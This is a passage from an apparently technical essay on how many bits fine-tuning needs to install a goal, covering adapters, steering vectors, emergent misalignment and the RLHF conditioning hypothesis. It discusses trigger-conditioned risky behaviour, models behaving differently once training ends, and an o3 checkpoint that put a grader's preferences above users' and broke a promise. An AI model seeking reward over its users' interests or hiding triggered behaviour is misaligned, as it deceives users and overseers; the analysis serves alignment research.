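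Such a small change was enough only with reinforcement learning. When the model learned from written solutions, changing 13 parameters brought it to 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the reinforcement learning result. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning to predict a written solution has to learn all its details, including those that don't help solve the problem, while a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt. Pre-training also uses written text, so the 208-bit result is a poor guide to how many bits pre-training would use to install anything.

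Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, put the length of an adapter into a formula that uses the simplicity prior. They trained a model with an ordinary adapter, trained a tiny adapter to imitate it, and rounded each of the tiny adapter's numbers to one of five values, or about 2.3 bits. The result was on average 14,796 times more compressible and kept 84–97% of the performance. Ignoring smaller terms, their theorem says that accuracy on new problems is unlikely to fall below accuracy on m training problems by more than

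√(C ln 2 / 2m),

where C is the adapter's length in bits. In three of their four domains m was roughly 450,000 and this penalty was 7–8 percentage points, which implies an adapter of several thousand bits. If C is 6,000, another 50 bits increases the penalty by about 0.03 points. The theorem holds however the training procedure chose the adapter, so it isn't evidence that gradient descent prefers short ones.

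### Why this doesn't bound the length of a goal

A model can get better at maths without any change in its goal. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the network and that only the style had to change, for example towards longer answers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers added to a network's activations. These vectors accounted for much of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The one in the last layer worked mostly by making the answer more likely to begin with words such as "To" and "Step". Beginning with "Step" may help a model solve more problems because of what usually follows that word.

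If the 208 bits installed a new goal, describing that goal takes at most 208 + c bits given the original model. If they changed only the style, they don't set an upper bound on the description length of any goal. The original model had already been trained as an assistant, so it could already have had the goal of solving the user's problem, and the 208 bits would then not include the description of that goal.

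An upper bound can also be far too high. In 2025, *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* recovered 73–90% of the performance of full fine-tuning in a model with 32 billion weights by training about 0.03% as many parameters. That is roughly 10 million parameters, or 150 million bits at 16 bits each. The difference from 208 bits probably has more to do with the type of adapter than with the behaviour. Even a bound of 208 bits is too loose to rank two goals whose description lengths may differ by a few dozen bits.

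### Pointing a network at a concept it already has

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence for short pointers. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose the risky option in various invented situations, without ever labelling an option as risky. The tuned model could then identify itself as risk-seeking. An adapter trained on a single layer added almost the same vector to the activations whatever the text was about. A steering vector trained directly worked at least as well as the adapter. In a model trained to be safe instead, the words closest to the vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

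Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the base model already represents the concept and uses it for many purposes, so training only has to push the activations towards it. This is close to Carlsmith's "go for that" instruction. It doesn't give a short code, however, because a vector contains many numbers and nobody measured how precise they have to be. When the team trained vectors for another task several times from different random starting points, the vectors had little similarity to one another. If many different vectors can point to the same concept, specifying one that works takes fewer bits than specifying a particular vector.

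The team also trained the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding the same vector to every prompt, with or without the trigger, was enough to produce this behaviour. They tentatively suggest that the vector made the network attend to something the trigger already carried. Adding a condition to a behaviour can therefore require less extra description than it seems to when the network already contains most of what the condition needs. This matters for an instrumental predictor, which has to behave differently once training is over. But the model failed to report that it had a trigger, so the wider generalisation seen in the other tasks didn't occur.

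### Narrow and general changes

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights by training a single adapter of the smallest standard kind on risky financial advice. Some of the model's answers to eight harmless questions were then harmful.

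Description length may explain why networks trained to give harmful advice on one topic also give it on others. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify "give harmful advice" and another 20 to specify "questions about money". The general disposition then takes 20 bits and the narrow one 40. If both fit the training data equally well, the simplicity prior makes the general one about a million times more likely. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for narrower solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that was better aligned outside the training topic and had a similar or lower training loss. This fits the explanation, but other schedules or methods might have produced one.

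The effect is also fragile. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of safe advice made the model behave well again and then resist further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the team matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could make the model misbehave again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes, but says that why it generalises so broadly is still contested. It also cites a finding that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The experiments so far can't support a precise claim about which disposition has the shorter description, or by how many bits.

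### A condition that the weights have to store

Fine-tuning also changes the comparison between prediction and outcome goals. A base model predicts text in general, under whatever condition the prompt supplies. If the prompt describes a careful doctor, the model predicts what a careful doctor would write. The weights don't have to store this condition because it is in the prompt. After fine-tuning, the model writes like a careful doctor without the prompt, so the weights have to store the condition.

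Hubinger and colleagues point out that this could remove the advantage of a prediction goal. A condition such as "the answer of an assistant that follows these rules and has this character" might be long. At 16 bits per token, a 1,000-token condition would take up to 16,000 bits, compared with 55 for the paperclip goal in the earlier toy example. An agent with a short outcome goal could work out at run time which behaviour gets a high reward and produce it, without storing the condition.

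Hubinger and colleagues call the more hopeful view the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers provide the reward. Under the hypothesis, a model trained this way is still a predictor, restricted to one condition. Developers could then aim for a condition they think is safe, but if training has instead produced an agent that pursues reward, there is no reason to expect a different condition to stop it. They consider the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain".

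There is a mathematical reason to take it seriously. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. If p₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible set of probabilities is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose the original model answers politely 25% of the time, and polite answers earn a reward of 1 while rude ones earn 0. When β is about 0.4, the formula multiplies the weight of polite answers by 12, which raises their share to 80%. As β approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, and the output distribution approaches that of the original model conditioned on politeness. However, the formula describes only the outputs, and an agent that wanted reward and took the penalty into account would aim for the same probabilities.

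Kirk's objection to evhub also applies to the length of the condition. If the agent's world model lets it work out what the people giving feedback favour, a predictor with the same world model could use a short condition such as "an answer that these people would rate highly" instead of storing 16,000 bits of rules. The long version is necessary only if the developers want something other than what gets a high rating, and their feedback wouldn't reliably train for that anyway.

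The small adapters are some evidence for the hypothesis, since they show that a useful condition can take few bits. Sinii and colleagues also found that their vectors worked in other models of the same family, which is expected if the vectors select behaviour that pre-training already made available. Emergent misalignment is also consistent with the hypothesis, because a predictor given harmful financial advice would predict that the same author gives harmful advice on other subjects. But most of the adapter results concern maths, where the reward is a simple check of the answer. A condition that captures good judgment in every situation could be much longer.

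The o3 experiment is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can select a bad condition for a predictor than that it turns the predictor into an agent. The late checkpoint put the grader's preferences ahead of those of the people it was supposed to serve. On evaluations designed to detect reward-seeking, explicit reasoning about graders appeared in 30–32% of the o3 checkpoints' transcripts. But a predictor conditioned on "this answer gets a high score" would also break its promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, so the late checkpoint's behavior doesn't rule out the hypothesis.

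Hubinger and colleagues describe how that second change could happen. Early in RLHF, the model might predict what a very helpful person would write. Because fine-tuning no longer requires it to predict every kind of text, gradient descent could discard most of its model of that person and keep only the part that plans, which would then choose the outputs directly. They suggest mixing pre-training text into the fine-tuning, or penalising departures from the original model, so that the network still needs its general ability to predict. They expect the hypothesis to hold more often if the path of training matters, because fine-tuning starts from a network that is plausibly a predictor. If the path doesn't matter, that starting point gives little protection, and a long condition would favour the agent.
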